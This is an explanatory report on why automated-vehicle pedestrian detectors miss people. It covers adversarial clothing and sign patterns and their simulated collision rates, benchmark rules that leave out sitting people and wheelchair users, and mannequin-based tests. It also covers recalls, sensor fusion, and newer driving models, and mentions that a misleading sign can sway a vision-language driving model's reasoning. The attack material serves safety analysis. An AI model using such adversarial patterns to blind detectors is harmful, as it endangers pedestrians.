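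Researchers first tested published patterns meant to hide stop signs from detectors. The most successful one had a 71.2 percent success rate against its detector, YOLOv2. Yet none of the patterns made the car run a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph.

The 71.2 percent is misleading because it is an average over nine distance ranges from 4 to 45 metres, and beyond 20 metres YOLOv2 didn't detect the unaltered sign either. The paper's figures for how often YOLOv2 missed the unaltered sign average 66.4 percent over the same ranges, so the pattern added only about 5 percentage points. At 5 to 10 metres, YOLOv2 still detected the altered sign in 90 percent of images.

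Tracking also helps the car. With Apollo's settings, the software drops an object only after six misses in a row. If misses were independent, a detector that misses an object in half of all images would miss it in all of any given six images in a row only 1.6 percent of the time. At a miss rate of 95 percent, that rises to 74 percent. The simulation treated misses as independent, but real misses tend to cluster, so it may underestimate how often tracking fails.

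People often cite such results to show that attacks on detectors don't matter in practice. But the same study found something different for pedestrians. With Xu and colleagues' T-shirt method, the simulated car hit the pedestrian in 47 percent of runs on average. Wang, Luo and colleagues then optimised the pattern for the distances at which a miss would still affect braking, and the average rose to 82 percent. These are the results, with ten runs for each figure:

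| Speed | Pattern | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | Original | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 25 mph | Redesigned | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| 30 mph | Original | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| 30 mph | Redesigned | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| 35 mph | Original | 100% | 80% | 60% |
| 35 mph | Redesigned | 100% | 100% | 90% |

A faster car must detect the person from farther away to brake in time. At 35 mph, the simulated car needs about 20 metres to brake, and YOLOv3 missed the wearer of the original pattern in 76 percent of images at 20 to 25 metres. At 25 mph, the car needs about 10 metres, and the detector missed the wearer in only 4 percent of images at 10 to 15 metres.

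This result seems to contradict Xu and colleagues, whose T-shirt worked best at close range. A likely explanation is that the simulation study counts every miss as a success for the T-shirt, even when the detector would have missed anyone at that distance. The published table has no collision rate for a pedestrian in ordinary clothes, so it's unclear how many of the collisions the T-shirt's pattern caused. The difference between the original and redesigned patterns is better evidence of the pattern's effect, since both were tested on the same detectors. The simulated car also relied on camera detections alone, without the lidar or radar that many automated vehicles have.

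### Who would do this?

Pedestrians have little obvious reason to wear adversarial clothing to fool cars. Someone whose clothing hides them from a car could be killed, and stopping a car only requires stepping in front of it. The early clothing studies mainly concern surveillance cameras, which the wearer has a reason to hide from.

Someone who wears a shirt with an adversarial pattern to avoid street cameras may unintentionally become harder for a car to detect too. Patterns transfer poorly between detectors, so the risk to any one wearer is probably small, but it would grow if many cameras and cars used similar detectors.

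The objection is also weaker when the attacker isn't the person at risk. A sign meant to make a car proceed endangers the people on the crossing, and whoever put it up can be far away. Someone could also give patterned clothing to another person who doesn't know what it does. An attacker using a phantom may want only to stop traffic, or to cause a rear-end collision by making a car brake suddenly. In the January 2020 version of the phantom research, Nassi, Nassi and colleagues argue that earlier attacks risked exposing the attacker's identity. A projector or a hacked billboard reduces that risk, since the attacker needn't be there and the image leaves no trace at the scene.

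They also wrote, more than six years ago, that attacks of this kind had not yet been encountered in the wild. The later cases described here, including the one in which a real Tesla stopped for a billboard, are all demonstrations by researchers, not documented attacks on other road users. But a real attack might go unrecognised. If a car braked for a projected figure, the police would probably record that it braked for no reason, and they might not think to test a victim's shirt against the car's detector.

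The clearest evidence so far that clothing can keep a production car from braking for a pedestrian comes from reflective strips, which aren't designed to deceive detectors.

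## Which people do benchmarks and vehicle tests leave out?

Most published miss rates for pedestrian detectors cover people who are upright, mostly visible and not too small in the image. In three of the main driving datasets, sitting people don't count towards the pedestrian score. A fourth dataset counts them but leaves out wheelchair users. Tests of production cars have a similar gap, because their mannequins stand, walk or run.

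The evidence here is mostly annotation rules, scoring code, test procedures and an owner's manual. The dataset rules apply to research detectors, while the vehicle tests and the manual concern driver-assistance functions. The methods for finding unknown failures also apply to driverless cars, but the published results for these methods come from research models.

### Counted, ignored or deleted

If a benchmark counts a person, failing to detect them counts as a miss. If it marks the person as "ignore", detecting them doesn't affect the score. If it deletes the person's bounding box, detecting them counts as a false alarm.

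KITTI, a dataset of street scenes from 2012, has a separate class for sitting people. *evaluate_object.cpp*, a slightly altered copy of KITTI's scoring program, scores only cars, pedestrians and cyclists, and ignores sitting people when it scores pedestrians. If an annotator labeled a wheelchair user as anything other than a pedestrian or a sitting person, the program would normally count a pedestrian box around that person as a false alarm.

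Zhang, Benenson and Schiele (2017), in *CityPersons*, sorted 35,016 people in 5,000 images by posture. They labelled 83 percent as pedestrians, meaning people who were walking, running or standing. Another 10 percent were riding bicycles or motorbikes, 5 percent were sitting, and about 2 percent were classed as "other person", a label for unusual postures such as stretching. Only the pedestrians count towards a detector's score. A wheelchair user doesn't fit the definition of a pedestrian, so they would go unscored. These rules have had a wide effect because researchers most commonly test pedestrian detectors on part of CityPersons, according to *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks*.

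Annotators for EuroCity Persons, the dataset that supplied the images for the study of legs and elbows described earlier, drew boxes around everyone they could see, including people who were sitting or lying down. Braun, Krebs and colleagues (2018) explain in *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* that people sitting or lying down have a separate tag and that the scoring ignores them. The dataset's public ranking ignores them too. The paper's main results cover only pedestrians, so they exclude wheelchair users, who count as riders, like cyclists.

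The EuroCity score still includes some people in unusual poses. Braun and colleagues found that the people their best detector missed included some in rare poses and some leaning on bicycles, but they don't say how many.

*nuScenes* (2020) has labels for 23 kinds of object. Its makers merged similar classes and dropped those with fewer than 10,000 annotations, which left ten for the detection task. *data card nuScenes*, a third-party summary, gives the number of boxes for each kind of person:

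| Original class | Boxes | Class in the detection task |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 208,240 | Pedestrian |
| Construction worker | 9,161 | Pedestrian |
| Child | 2,066 | Pedestrian |
| Police officer | 727 | Pedestrian |
| Pushchair | 1,072 | None |
| Wheelchair | 503 | None |
| Personal mobility device | 395 | None |

Rarity alone doesn't explain which classes are missing. Police officers also have far fewer than 10,000 boxes, but the makers kept them in by merging them with other pedestrians. Merging wheelchair users too would have enlarged the pedestrian class by only 0.2 percent. The makers may have kept wheelchair users separate because a wheelchair changes the size and shape of the box.

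The nuScenes paper says that the benchmark's scoring ignores bicycle racks but mentions no such exemption for wheelchairs. If there is none, the scoring counts it as a false alarm when a detector labels a wheelchair user "pedestrian", even though a car would be right to brake for that person. Training a detector to score well on this benchmark could then make it slightly worse at finding wheelchair users.

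nuScenes does more to include people who sit or lie down. *nuscenes dataset*, the data-loading code in the popular toolkit MMDetection3D, lists "sitting or lying down" as an attribute of pedestrians rather than a separate class, so these people count towards the pedestrian score. The benchmark also matches detections by distance on the ground, with limits from 0.5 to 4 metres, so a badly shaped box around someone lying down can still count as a match.

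| Dataset | People sitting or lying | Wheelchair users |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Sitting people ignored | No scored class of their own |
| CityPersons | Ignored | Ignored, whichever label they have |
| EuroCity Persons | Ignored | Counted as riders |
| nuScenes | Counted as pedestrians | Removed |

The Caltech test described earlier doesn't seem to exclude anyone for their posture. *Pedestrian Detection* (Hasan, Liao and colleagues, 2022) lists its usual test groups, which depend only on a person's height in the image and how much of them is visible. But the CityPersons paper, by Zhang and colleagues, counts only 1,273 different people in Caltech's training images, so few of them can be in unusual postures. The classes Waymo lists for its Open Dataset include pedestrians, bicyclists and motorcyclists, but none for wheelchair users or for posture. To score wheelchair users or people in particular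 postures separately, a tester would have to label them first.

The datasets also differ in how they treat likenesses of people. CityPersons ignores posters, statues, mannequins and reflections, so a detector isn't penalized for marking them as people. Braun and colleagues count these detections as false alarms, because a car might brake for them. In their results, posters and reflections were among the main sources of false alarms, along with clothes that nobody was wearing.

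### Reasons for leaving people out

Some of these rules have reasonable grounds. Many people who sit near a road are at café tables or on benches, where a car doesn't need to brake for them. It is also hard to draw consistent boxes around sitting people. For pedestrians, the CityPersons annotators drew a line from the top of the head to the midpoint between the feet, and software turned it into a box whose width was 0.41 times its height. Zhang and colleagues found no equivalent rule for sitting people or unusual postures, so those people have only a box around their visible parts.

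The exclusion affects training as well as scoring. When Zhang and colleagues trained their own detectors on CityPersons, they used only pedestrians as examples of people. They did not use sitting people as examples of background either, which is better than teaching the detectors to treat them as background. But the detectors still never learned from CityPersons that someone sitting down is a person.

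Minimum heights can exclude people on the ground a second time. cvlibs' *Object Detection Evaluation 2012*, the official KITTI results page, ranks detectors on boxes at least 25 pixels high. The usual minimum is 40 pixels for EuroCity Persons and 50 for CityPersons. With the camera from the earlier examples, people reach these heights at roughly the following distances:

| Minimum height | Standing adult | Adult lying across the road |
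|---|---|---|
| 25 pixels | 68 m | 11 m |
| 40 pixels | 43 m | 8 m |
| 50 pixels | 34 m | 6 m |

In the earlier example, a car at 50 km/h needed 20.7 metres to stop. With this camera, a benchmark that counted people lying down but kept the usual minimum box height would therefore test detectors on them only when the car was too close to stop in time. The datasets' cameras have different lenses and resolutions, so the distances would differ, but someone standing would still count from five or six times as far away as someone lying down. A minimum based on the longer side of the box would remove most of this difference.

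### A failure the average hides

Suppose a test set contains 10,000 pedestrians, of whom 50 are non-upright. A detector misses 5 percent of the upright people and 60 percent of the others. Its overall miss rate is

(9,950 × 0.05 + 50 × 0.60) / 10,000 = 527.5 / 10,000 ≈ 5.3%

The detector's overall miss rate would be 5.0 percent if it missed non-upright people no more often than upright ones, and 5.5 percent if it missed all 50 non-upright people. A test on 10,000 people has a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points, so chance alone could produce a difference of 0.3 points.

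The average miss rate also affects what engineers choose to work on. Halving the miss rate for non-upright people, from 60 to 30 percent, would mean 15 fewer people missed and lower the average by 0.15 points. Lowering the rate for upright people from 5 to 4.8 percent would improve the average slightly more, and might be much easier because the training data contain so many upright people.

Braun and colleagues consider it acceptable for a driver-assistance function to detect about 90 percent of people if it causes essentially no false alarms. The detector in the example would meet the 90 percent mark because it finds 94.7 percent of people overall, even though it finds only 40 percent of those who are not upright.

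One remedy is to give more weight to groups who are more likely to die. People lying on the road were 8.3 percent of the pedestrian deaths in the Japanese records. With that weight for the non-upright group, the example's miss rate becomes

0.917 × 5% + 0.083 × 60% ≈ 9.6%

This is only a rough illustration because the Japanese deaths involved human drivers and the non-upright group also includes people who sit or crouch. Reporting a separate miss rate for each group is simpler, and Barua's checklist for non-upright pedestrians recommends it.

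Benchmarks already report separate results for people who are partly hidden. One detector that Hasan and colleagues tested on EuroCity Persons had a log-average miss rate of 6.6 percent for people who were mostly visible and 33.3 percent for those who were heavily hidden. Researchers could do the same for posture now, because the labels available to them for the EuroCity training and validation images include a tag for sitting and lying. The results would mostly describe people who are sitting, since the same tag covers both postures.

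A test with few non-upright people would give imprecise results. With 50 such people, a measured miss rate of 60 percent has a margin of error of about 14 points. Reducing that to 5 points would take about 370 people. The 500 CityPersons images that researchers usually test on show 3,938 people, of whom perhaps 80 are in the class for unusual postures.

### Upright mannequins

The US standard that NHTSA adopted in 2024, FMVSS 127, requires a car to avoid hitting mannequins on a test track by braking. In some tests, an adult mannequin enters the car's path, walking from the right or running from the left. In others, it stands in the lane or walks along it. A child mannequin runs out from behind parked cars. Some tests take place in the dark.

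None of these mannequins sits, crouches, lies on the road, uses a wheelchair or carries an umbrella. A car could therefore meet the standard even if its automatic emergency braking never responded to anyone on the ground.

FMVSS 127 also tests for false alarms. In one test, the car drives over a steel plate like those that cover holes at roadworks, and it must not brake hard. The standard has no test that requires the car to brake for a person lying on the road, so a manufacturer could pass both the braking and false-alarm tests by making its AEB less sensitive to low objects.

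Euro NCAP, which awards safety ratings to new cars in Europe, has also based its pedestrian tests on upright adult and child mannequins. By 2025, the mannequins crossed in front of the car, walked along the road, crossed a side road the car was turning into, or were behind the car as it reversed. The turning and reversing tests add places and angles that a simple crossing doesn't cover, but no other postures.

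Laboratories use standard mannequins so that every car is tested against a target that looks the same to a camera and returns the same radar echo. But Kidd and Spivey point out in their study of reflective strips that manufacturers may tune AEB narrowly to that appearance. Adding a single mannequin lying down would help, but manufacturers could tune their systems to that one too. A laboratory could reduce this problem by choosing the mannequin's posture and clothing for each car at random from a large set and announcing them only after the test.

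### Limits in an owner's manual

Manufacturers sometimes describe such gaps in their owner's manuals. The manual for Acura's 2015 TLX lists the limits of a driver-assistance function that warns of collisions, under the heading *Forward Collision Warning (FCW) with Pedestrian Detection*. The function may fail to detect pedestrians in these cases:

- the pedestrian is squatting
- the surroundings or the pedestrian's belongings "alter the pedestrian's shape"
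- the pedestrian is shorter than about 1 metre or taller than about 2 metres
- a group of people is walking side by side in front of the car

Many three-year-olds are less than a metre tall, which puts them below the manual's minimum height. An adult sitting on the road, at about 90 centimetres, and someone lying down, at about 25, are below it too, though the manual mentions neither posture. The manual also lists mobility scooters among its general limits for detecting vehicles.

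The manual gives no failure rates. A manufacturer has a legal incentive to list every limit it can think of, so a car may do better than its manual suggests, though it may also do worse in ways nobody listed. The TLX manual is more than ten years old, and newer cars have different sensors and software. It is still evidence that a manufacturer knew about the problems with squatting people and altered outlines by 2015, several years before the track tests with umbrellas and reflective strips.

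### How engineers look for failures nobody has listed

One method is to list everything that might go wrong. ISO 21448 is an international standard for hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a detector missing a kneeling person because it never learned what one looks like. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them, and aims to make known hazards safe enough and identify unknown ones. UL 4600, an American standard for driverless vehicles, calls for a written argument from the developer that the vehicle is safe and includes long lists of things to consider. Koopman, who analysed the Cruise crash, led its drafting.

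No one seems to have published a figure for how many later failures such lists had anticipated. Someone also has to act on a listed hazard, which Uber failed to do with jaywalkers.

Simulation lets engineers try postures that would be dangerous or tedious to stage, but trying every combination is rarely practical. With ten joint angles at five settings each, a simulated person has almost ten million possible postures. Combining those with eight directions, five distances and three kinds of lighting gives 1.2 billion images, which would take more than four months to test at 100 images per second.

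Engineers therefore usually test a random sample. If a fraction p of all combinations causes a failure, the chance of finding at least one failure in n random tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a failure affects one combination in 10,000, testing 1,000 random combinations has about a 10 percent chance of finding it, and testing 30,000 has a 95 percent chance. A guided search can be faster. It changes a pose slightly, keeps the change if the detector's confidence score falls, and repeats. But it can get stuck at a pose where every small change raises the score, even if a very different pose would score much lower.

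Random sampling works well when failures are common, as they were in Alcorn and colleagues' experiments with vehicles and other traffic objects. Huang and Ramanan used randomly posed human figures mainly for training, so their work doesn't show how many distinct failures sampling random poses would find.

Perturbation tests start from an image the detector gets right and change one thing at a time. They need little new annotation, because the engineer knows the person is still there after being tilted or moved to another part of the road. They can also show how small a change to an ordinary scene would cause a failure. Alcorn and colleagues found that rotating a traffic object by 8 to 10 degrees could be enough, but that figure doesn't carry over to pedestrians.

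The changed image also has to remain realistic. Pasting leaves hard edges, so engineers who paste a person onto a motorway should also paste the same person onto a pavement, to separate the effect of the edges from the effect of the unusual place.

Companies with many vehicles on the road can also search their recordings for moments when a safety driver took over, when the camera and lidar disagreed, or when a person first appeared in the tracking data only 10 metres ahead. Labels that keep changing, as Herzberg's did in Tempe, are another possible sign of a misread pedestrian. If the fleet had encountered people pushing bicycles before, a search for tracks like hers might have found those encounters.

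There seems to be no published figure for the share of failures that this kind of search finds. The search also can't show how often failures happen, because the engineers have selected unusual moments. For EuroCity Persons, Braun and colleagues instead took one image every four seconds from 53 hours of video, without any further selection. Those images fairly represent ordinary traffic in those cities but include very few people lying on the road. A company would need both selected unusual moments to find failures and regularly sampled images to estimate how common they are.

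### Why no search proves that the list is complete

Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many fish live in a lake without catching them all. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and then count the marked fish in their next catch. If most of that catch is unmarked, many fish remain uncaught.

Engineers can adapt this method. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a search in simulation finds 40 kinds of failure and a search of fleet data finds 30, of which 12 are the same. The estimated total is

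40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The two searches together have found 58 kinds of failure, so about 42 remain unknown. The engineers would also have to decide what counts as one kind, because treating kneeling and crouching as the same kind would change all of these numbers.

The estimate is probably too low, because it assumes that the two searches are independent and that every failure is equally easy to find. But both searches are likely to find the obvious failures and miss the obscure ones. If they had 25 failures in common instead of 12, the estimated total would be only 48, even if there were dozens of obscure failures that neither could find.

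Searches of simulated images and fleet data can miss some failures altogether. A simulator can vary only what its makers have built into it, so if it has no model of someone with their legs sticking out from under a car, as in the Cruise crash, it will not produce that image however many it generates. In fleet data, if every sensor misses a person at the roadside and the car passes safely, nothing in the vehicle's detections marks the moment as unusual, so nobody has a reason to look at the recording.

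The results also apply only to the software version that the engineers tested. Retraining a network changes its response to many images, so it can fix one failure and introduce another. Engineers can rerun the old tests on each new version, but those tests check only for known failures.

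## Do more sensors, more data or newer models solve it?

All three help, but results so far don't show that any of them solves the problem. Extra sensors can detect a person the camera misses, but the software may still ignore the object. Adding rare scenes to the training data has produced small gains. The newest driving models do fairly well on rare scenes overall, but their published scores average pedestrian scenes with ten other kinds. It may be easier to make some misreadings harmless, by changing what the car does when its software's classification is uncertain, than to prevent them.

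The evidence on braking and obstacles comes from recalls and incident reports, mostly about driverless cars. The evidence on training data, pose and newer models comes from tests of research models on recorded or simulated driving, and from Waymo's own descriptions of its system.

### Two ways to combine sensors

Lidar and radar can register an obstacle without recognising it as a person, which makes them an obvious backup for a camera. How much they help depends on the rule that combines their data. The figures in this table are invented, and assume that the camera and lidar detectors make independent errors:

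| The car brakes for | People missed | Needless braking per 1,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| Camera detections | 20% | 5 times |
| Lidar detections | 10% | 3 times |
| Detections by either | 2% | About 8 times |
| Only detections by both | 28% | Almost never |

A person lying on the ground is a small, low target for both the camera and the lidar, so in practice the two sensors would miss some of the same people. If the camera missed everyone the lidar missed, a car that braked whenever either sensor detected someone would still miss 10 percent of people.

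A manufacturer worried about false alarms may prefer to require that its sensors agree, as the software in at least one car in the reflective-strip test apparently did.

The thermal camera in Barua and Hitosugi's simulation is still the clearest recent example of a different sensor improving detection of people on the ground. But a higher detection rate helps only if the rest of the software acts on the detections.

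### Braking for something without a name

Class-agnostic obstacle detection looks for anything solid in the car's path, whatever it is. One common method is an occupancy grid, which divides the ground around the car into small cells and estimates the probability that each contains something solid. Every lidar scan updates the estimate:

new odds = old odds × P(scan result if occupied) / P(scan result if empty)

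Suppose the lidar gets a return from an occupied cell in 70 percent of scans and from an empty one in 5 percent, because of dust or noise. Each return multiplies the odds of occupancy by 14. Starting from odds of 1 to 1,000, the probability that the cell is occupied rises to 1.4 percent after one return, 16 percent after two and 73 percent after three. At ten scans a second, three returns take about 0.3 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 4 metres. A scan without a return cuts the odds to about a third of their previous value, so the estimate rises more slowly for a body that only one or two scan lines can hit.

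The grid's main advantage is that it needs no training pictures of people lying down or in costume. The Cruise taxi finally braked in response to occupied space, not a "pedestrian" label.

But a plastic bag, a cloud of steam and a low branch can occupy cells too. Developers therefore add a step to decide which obstacles matter, and this step can go wrong even when detection works. In 2024 a driverless Waymo car struck a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley while pulling over at low speed. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049*, one of the conditions for such a collision was that the perception system gave the pole "a low damage score". The system had evidently detected the pole but underestimated the harm in hitting it. The map also lacked a hard edge between the pole and the road. Waymo updated the software and the map for all 672 cars in its fleet, according to ABC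 News' *Waymo recalls more than 600 self-driving vehicles for software, map updates*.

A second recall covered 1,212 Waymo cars that could drive into chains and gates. CBS News' *Waymo recalls roughly 1,200 self-driving vehicles prone to hitting road barriers* cites 16 reports of such collisions, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* records no injuries. These cars have lidar, radar and cameras. Hitting a pole or chain is different from hitting a person, and a person whom the software recognises would presumably get a high damage score. But someone under a blanket might not, because the software needs some idea of what an object is to estimate the harm of hitting it.

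Braking for everything would also hurt people. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) attributes four collisions partly to hard braking by Zoox's automated driving system. Each involved a vulnerable road user (a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist), and three caused injuries. Zoox acknowledged in its recall that the software could wrongly anticipate a collision, and NHTSA concluded from Zoox's data that an update had fixed the problem.

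Waymo and Zoox vehicles also injured dozens of test drivers in 2025, most commonly by braking suddenly, often for debris that wasn't there. This comes from Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*, which summarises a September 2026 TechCrunch investigation based on incomplete workplace-safety records.

A simple model shows why the choice is hard. Let p be the probability that an unidentified object is a person, H the harm of hitting a person and B the expected harm of a needless emergency stop. If the car can stop in time, braking is worthwhile when

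p × H > (1 − p) × B, which means p > B / (B + H)

If H is 1,000 times B, the car should brake whenever p exceeds about 0.1 percent. So if one in 500 unidentified objects on the road is a person, the car should brake for all of them, even though 499 of every 500 stops would be needless. Few passengers would accept that, so developers have a strong reason to rule out harmless objects first, with something like a damage score.

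### Collecting rare scenes

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually clear account of how Waymo searches its recordings for rare events. Automatic rules and a language model selected 6,888 miles from logs covering 6.39 million. Human reviewers kept about 30 percent of that, or 0.03 percent of the original distance. The resulting public dataset has 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each, in eleven groups that include pedestrians, cyclists, roadworks and debris.

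The criteria for the pedestrian group cover people who are hard to see as they cross, who behave so unexpectedly that the car must take emergency action, or who make unsafe moves around the car. Posture, clothing and wheelchairs are not among the criteria. The criteria also depend on labels from automatic detection and tracking, so the group can leave out a person whom that software missed. Another group, "Spotlight", comes from searches for particular unusual objects using Google's Gemini model. The same kind of search might find people on the ground, if someone asks for them.

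To score a driving model on these scenes, human raters choose three possible five-second paths for the car and grade each from 0 to 10. The model proposes a path of its own, which Xu and colleagues compare with the graded ones 3 and 5 seconds ahead:

score = s × 0.1^max(e − 1, 0)

Here s is the grade of the raters' path, and e is the model's distance from that path divided by the permitted distance, using the worse of the errors along the road and to the side. A model within the permitted distance gets the full grade. The final score uses the best match among the raters' three paths and can't fall below 4.

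For a car that starts at 40 km/h or more, a model's path can differ from the rated path by up to 4 metres along the road after 3 seconds and 7.2 metres after 5 seconds. If raters give 10 points to a path on which the car stops within 3 seconds, 2 metres short of a woman on the road, a model whose path ends 3 metres further on would hit her and still score 10. The score measures whether a model chooses a sensible manoeuvre, but not whether the car stops in time.

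With that limitation, it does give a measure of what rare scenes add. Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025), in *Poutine*, trained a vision-language model on 83 hours of ordinary driving in Japan and 11 hours of Waymo's rare scenes, and also tested versions with less training:

| Training | Score on Waymo's validation scenes |
|---|---|
| No training on driving | 5.59 |
| Ordinary Japanese driving | 7.74 |
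| Waymo's rare scenes | 7.95 |
| Both | 8.12 |
| For comparison: the driving Waymo recorded | 8.13 |

Adding the rare scenes to the ordinary ones raised the score by 0.38 points. Part of that gain may come from training on footage from Waymo's cameras on American roads, because the test scenes were filmed the same way. When Xu and colleagues added the rare scenes in a separate experiment with a simpler model, the score rose by only 0.08 points, from 7.14 to 7.22.

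Training on more varied pictures of people can also help detectors, even when the pictures come from a different dataset than the test images. Hasan and colleagues trained a detector on two large, varied collections of images of people and tested it on CityPersons. Its log-average miss rate was 12.8 percent, close to the 11.2 percent of a similar detector trained on CityPersons itself. But the CityPersons benchmark leaves out sitting people and unusual postures, so the result doesn't show whether the extra variety helps with them.

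### A pedestrian dressed as a dinosaur

Some scenes are too rare or too dangerous to record, so companies generate them. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes one system for doing this. A world model is a network that generates how a scene looks and how it changes as the car moves through it. Waymo started with Genie 3, a general-purpose world model that Google DeepMind had trained on a vast number of videos, and trained it further to produce matching camera images and lidar data. Engineers can change the car's route, move other road users or describe a scene in words. The published examples include a tornado, an elephant and a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex.

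Only the T-rex example directly concerns an unusual appearance, and Waymo presents it as a short clip. The company doesn't report whether its software labelled the figure a pedestrian, how many costumes it tried or whether training on such scenes reduced errors on real ones. Waymo says simulation prepares its cars for rare events, which is plausible, but its post doesn't include any measurements of this.

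Measuring the effect of the generated scenes would require training two versions of the same detector, one with the scenes and one without, and testing both on real people in costumes absent from both training sets. Huang and Ramanan did something similar in 2017 with their animated figures and real photographs, and found a clear gain.

Generated lidar data need a separate check. Genie 3 learned from ordinary video, and Waymo trained it further to turn that knowledge into lidar returns. If Waymo's cars have never scanned a large inflatable costume, the simulated returns from one are an extrapolation. A car could pass the simulated test and fail the real one because the real fabric reflects laser pulses differently from the simulated fabric. Scanning a few real costumes in a car park would show how accurate the simulation is.

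### Joints instead of boxes

A box shows where a person is but not whether they are standing, sitting or waving. Pose estimation adds keypoints, the positions of joints such as shoulders, knees and ankles. Waymo's *Utilizing key point and pose estimation for the task of autonomous driving* (2022) explains that the direction of someone's head often indicates where they plan to go, while their body shows where they are already heading. It also claims that keypoints help Waymo's cars recognise the motion of someone propelling a wheelchair, and recognise a person when only an arm or leg is visible. The post gives no figures for any of this.

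Training such a system normally requires people to mark joints in three dimensions, which is slow and expensive. Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-modal 3D Human Pose Estimation with 2D Weak Supervision in Autonomous Driving*, a paper from Waymo and Google, avoided this by using joints that annotators had marked on flat camera images. The camera and lidar are calibrated, so the researchers knew where each laser point falls in the image. To estimate the 3D position of a joint, they averaged the points around it and gave the nearest ones the most weight:

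joint position = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(−T dᵢ²) / Σⱼ exp(−T dⱼ²)

Here xᵢ is the 3D position of a laser point, dᵢ is its distance in pixels from the marked joint, and T controls how quickly a point's weight falls as dᵢ grows. Suppose T = 0.5 and three laser points lie near a wrist. The first is on the sleeve, 1 pixel from the mark and 20.1 metres from the car. The second is also on the sleeve, 2 pixels from the mark and 20.2 metres from the car. The third is on a wall, 4 pixels from the mark and 24 metres from the car. The sleeve points get nearly all the weight, so the wrist's estimated distance from the car is 20.1 metres.

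If the wall point is the nearest instead, 1 pixel from the mark, and the sleeve points are 2 and 4 pixels away, the estimate jumps to 23.3 metres, putting the wrist about 3 metres behind the sleeve. The researchers give less weight in training to joints with no laser point close by, but that wouldn't catch this error, because the wall point is close in the image. The method assumes that the laser points are dense and that depth changes little around each joint. Both assumptions are doubtful for a thin arm, or for someone lying 30 metres away who is hit by only one or two scan lines.

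The network itself works in two stages. A camera network first estimates how likely each pixel is to be each joint. The software attaches these estimates to the laser points, and a second network uses the points to predict the 3D joints. As an extra training task, it also learns which joint each point is closest to. The researchers trained the system on 155,182 pedestrians with 2D labels and checked it against 986 with 3D labels:

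| Input | Accuracy in 3D | Average error per joint | Accuracy for wrists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 51.7% | 13.9 cm | 46.0% |
| Lidar | 59.6% | 10.8 cm | 30.4% |
| Both | 63.1% | 10.3 cm | 47.0% |

The camera version also used laser points, but only to convert its 2D estimates to 3D. Combining the sensors helped most with small body parts such as wrists, which are hard to locate from laser points alone. Waymo's system has probably improved since 2021. The researchers show pictures of people in irregular poses or with large objects, but break down their main results by joint, not by posture.

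This method starts with a person the car has already detected, so it can't find anyone the detector missed. After detection, it could help by showing that a person beside the road is sitting or that someone in a wheelchair is moving backwards.

Distance also limits pose estimation. Priisalu (2023) notes in *Semantic and Articulated Pedestrian Sensing Onboard a Moving Vehicle* that lidar methods lag behind image methods at estimating the pose of distant people, and that most planning models for automated vehicles ignore pose. In Waymo's *Pose Estimation* challenge, entrants had to find the joints of people up to 25 metres away. Under the assumptions used earlier, a car needs 20.7 metres to stop from 50 km/h but 28 metres from 60 km/h, which is beyond the challenge's range.

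### Newer models on rare road scenes

An ordinary detector must choose from a short list of labels, which can work badly for unusual objects. *CODA* (2022) tested detectors trained on large driving datasets on 1,500 real scenes with more than 30 kinds of object. Their average recall was at most 12.8 percent, meaning they found few of the objects. A detector designed to notice unfamiliar objects also failed to identify them reliably.

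Open-vocabulary detectors are not limited to a fixed list of categories, so an engineer can search for "a person lying on the road" without collecting new training pictures. However, they still made many errors in the 2025 tests described earlier, which used objects rather than people in unusual poses.

Vision-language models can describe a scene and suggest what to do. *Automated Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models on Self-driving Corner Cases* (2024) extends CODA to test this, with 9,768 scenes and questions about the whole scene, particular objects and how to drive. It groups pedestrians with other vulnerable road users, so a score for that group wouldn't show how a model handles someone on the ground.

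In principle, an end-to-end model can steer around a person without ever deciding what they are. These are the scores of six such models on the test scenes from Waymo's rare-event dataset:

| Model | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Poutine | Vision-language | 7.99 |
| UniPlan | Diffusion | 7.78 |
| HMVLM | Vision-language | 7.74 |
| DiffusionLTF | Diffusion | 7.72 |
| AutoVLA | Vision-language | 7.56 |
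| Swin-Trajectory | Small image network | 7.54 |

The ability to use language doesn't guarantee that a model will do well. Poutine, a vision-language model, won Waymo's 2025 challenge, but another model of that type did hardly better than the small image network. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, also finds more variation among models that use language than among those that don't.

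Language seems to help mainly during training. When Rowe and colleagues removed the written explanations from Poutine's training data, its score on the validation scenes fell from 8.12 to 7.94. Making the trained model reason in words before choosing a path didn't help; it scored 8.08. Written reasoning can also let a misleading sign change the model's decision.

There seems to be no published score for the pedestrian scenes alone. *SUV* (2026), a paper on driving models that generate video, confirms that the overall score is the average of the scores for the eleven groups. Calculating it therefore requires a pedestrian score, but the papers report only the average. Poutine's average is consistent with the minimum score of 4 on pedestrians and about 8.4 on everything else, though nothing suggests that it scored this way.

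*Safe2Drive* (2026) comes closer to a useful breakdown. It tests end-to-end models in a simulator and compares results by type of scenario, including jaywalking and people hidden behind vehicles or buildings. It also considers whether the car tried to brake before a collision, which a collision count leaves out. The scenario types concern where people walk and what hides them. Similar routes with people lying, kneeling or using wheelchairs would test posture and mobility aids.

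### When the car isn't sure

A car can also be designed to cope with its own mistakes. One step is to keep an object's position history when its label changes, as Uber's software did after the Tempe crash. A further step is to keep several possible labels at once. Suppose the software considers a woman with a bicycle 40 percent likely to be a pedestrian, 40 percent a cyclist and 20 percent something else. If it predicts that a pedestrian there would enter the car's lane with a probability of 60 percent, a cyclist 10 percent and anything else 20 percent, the combined probability is

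0.4 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 32%

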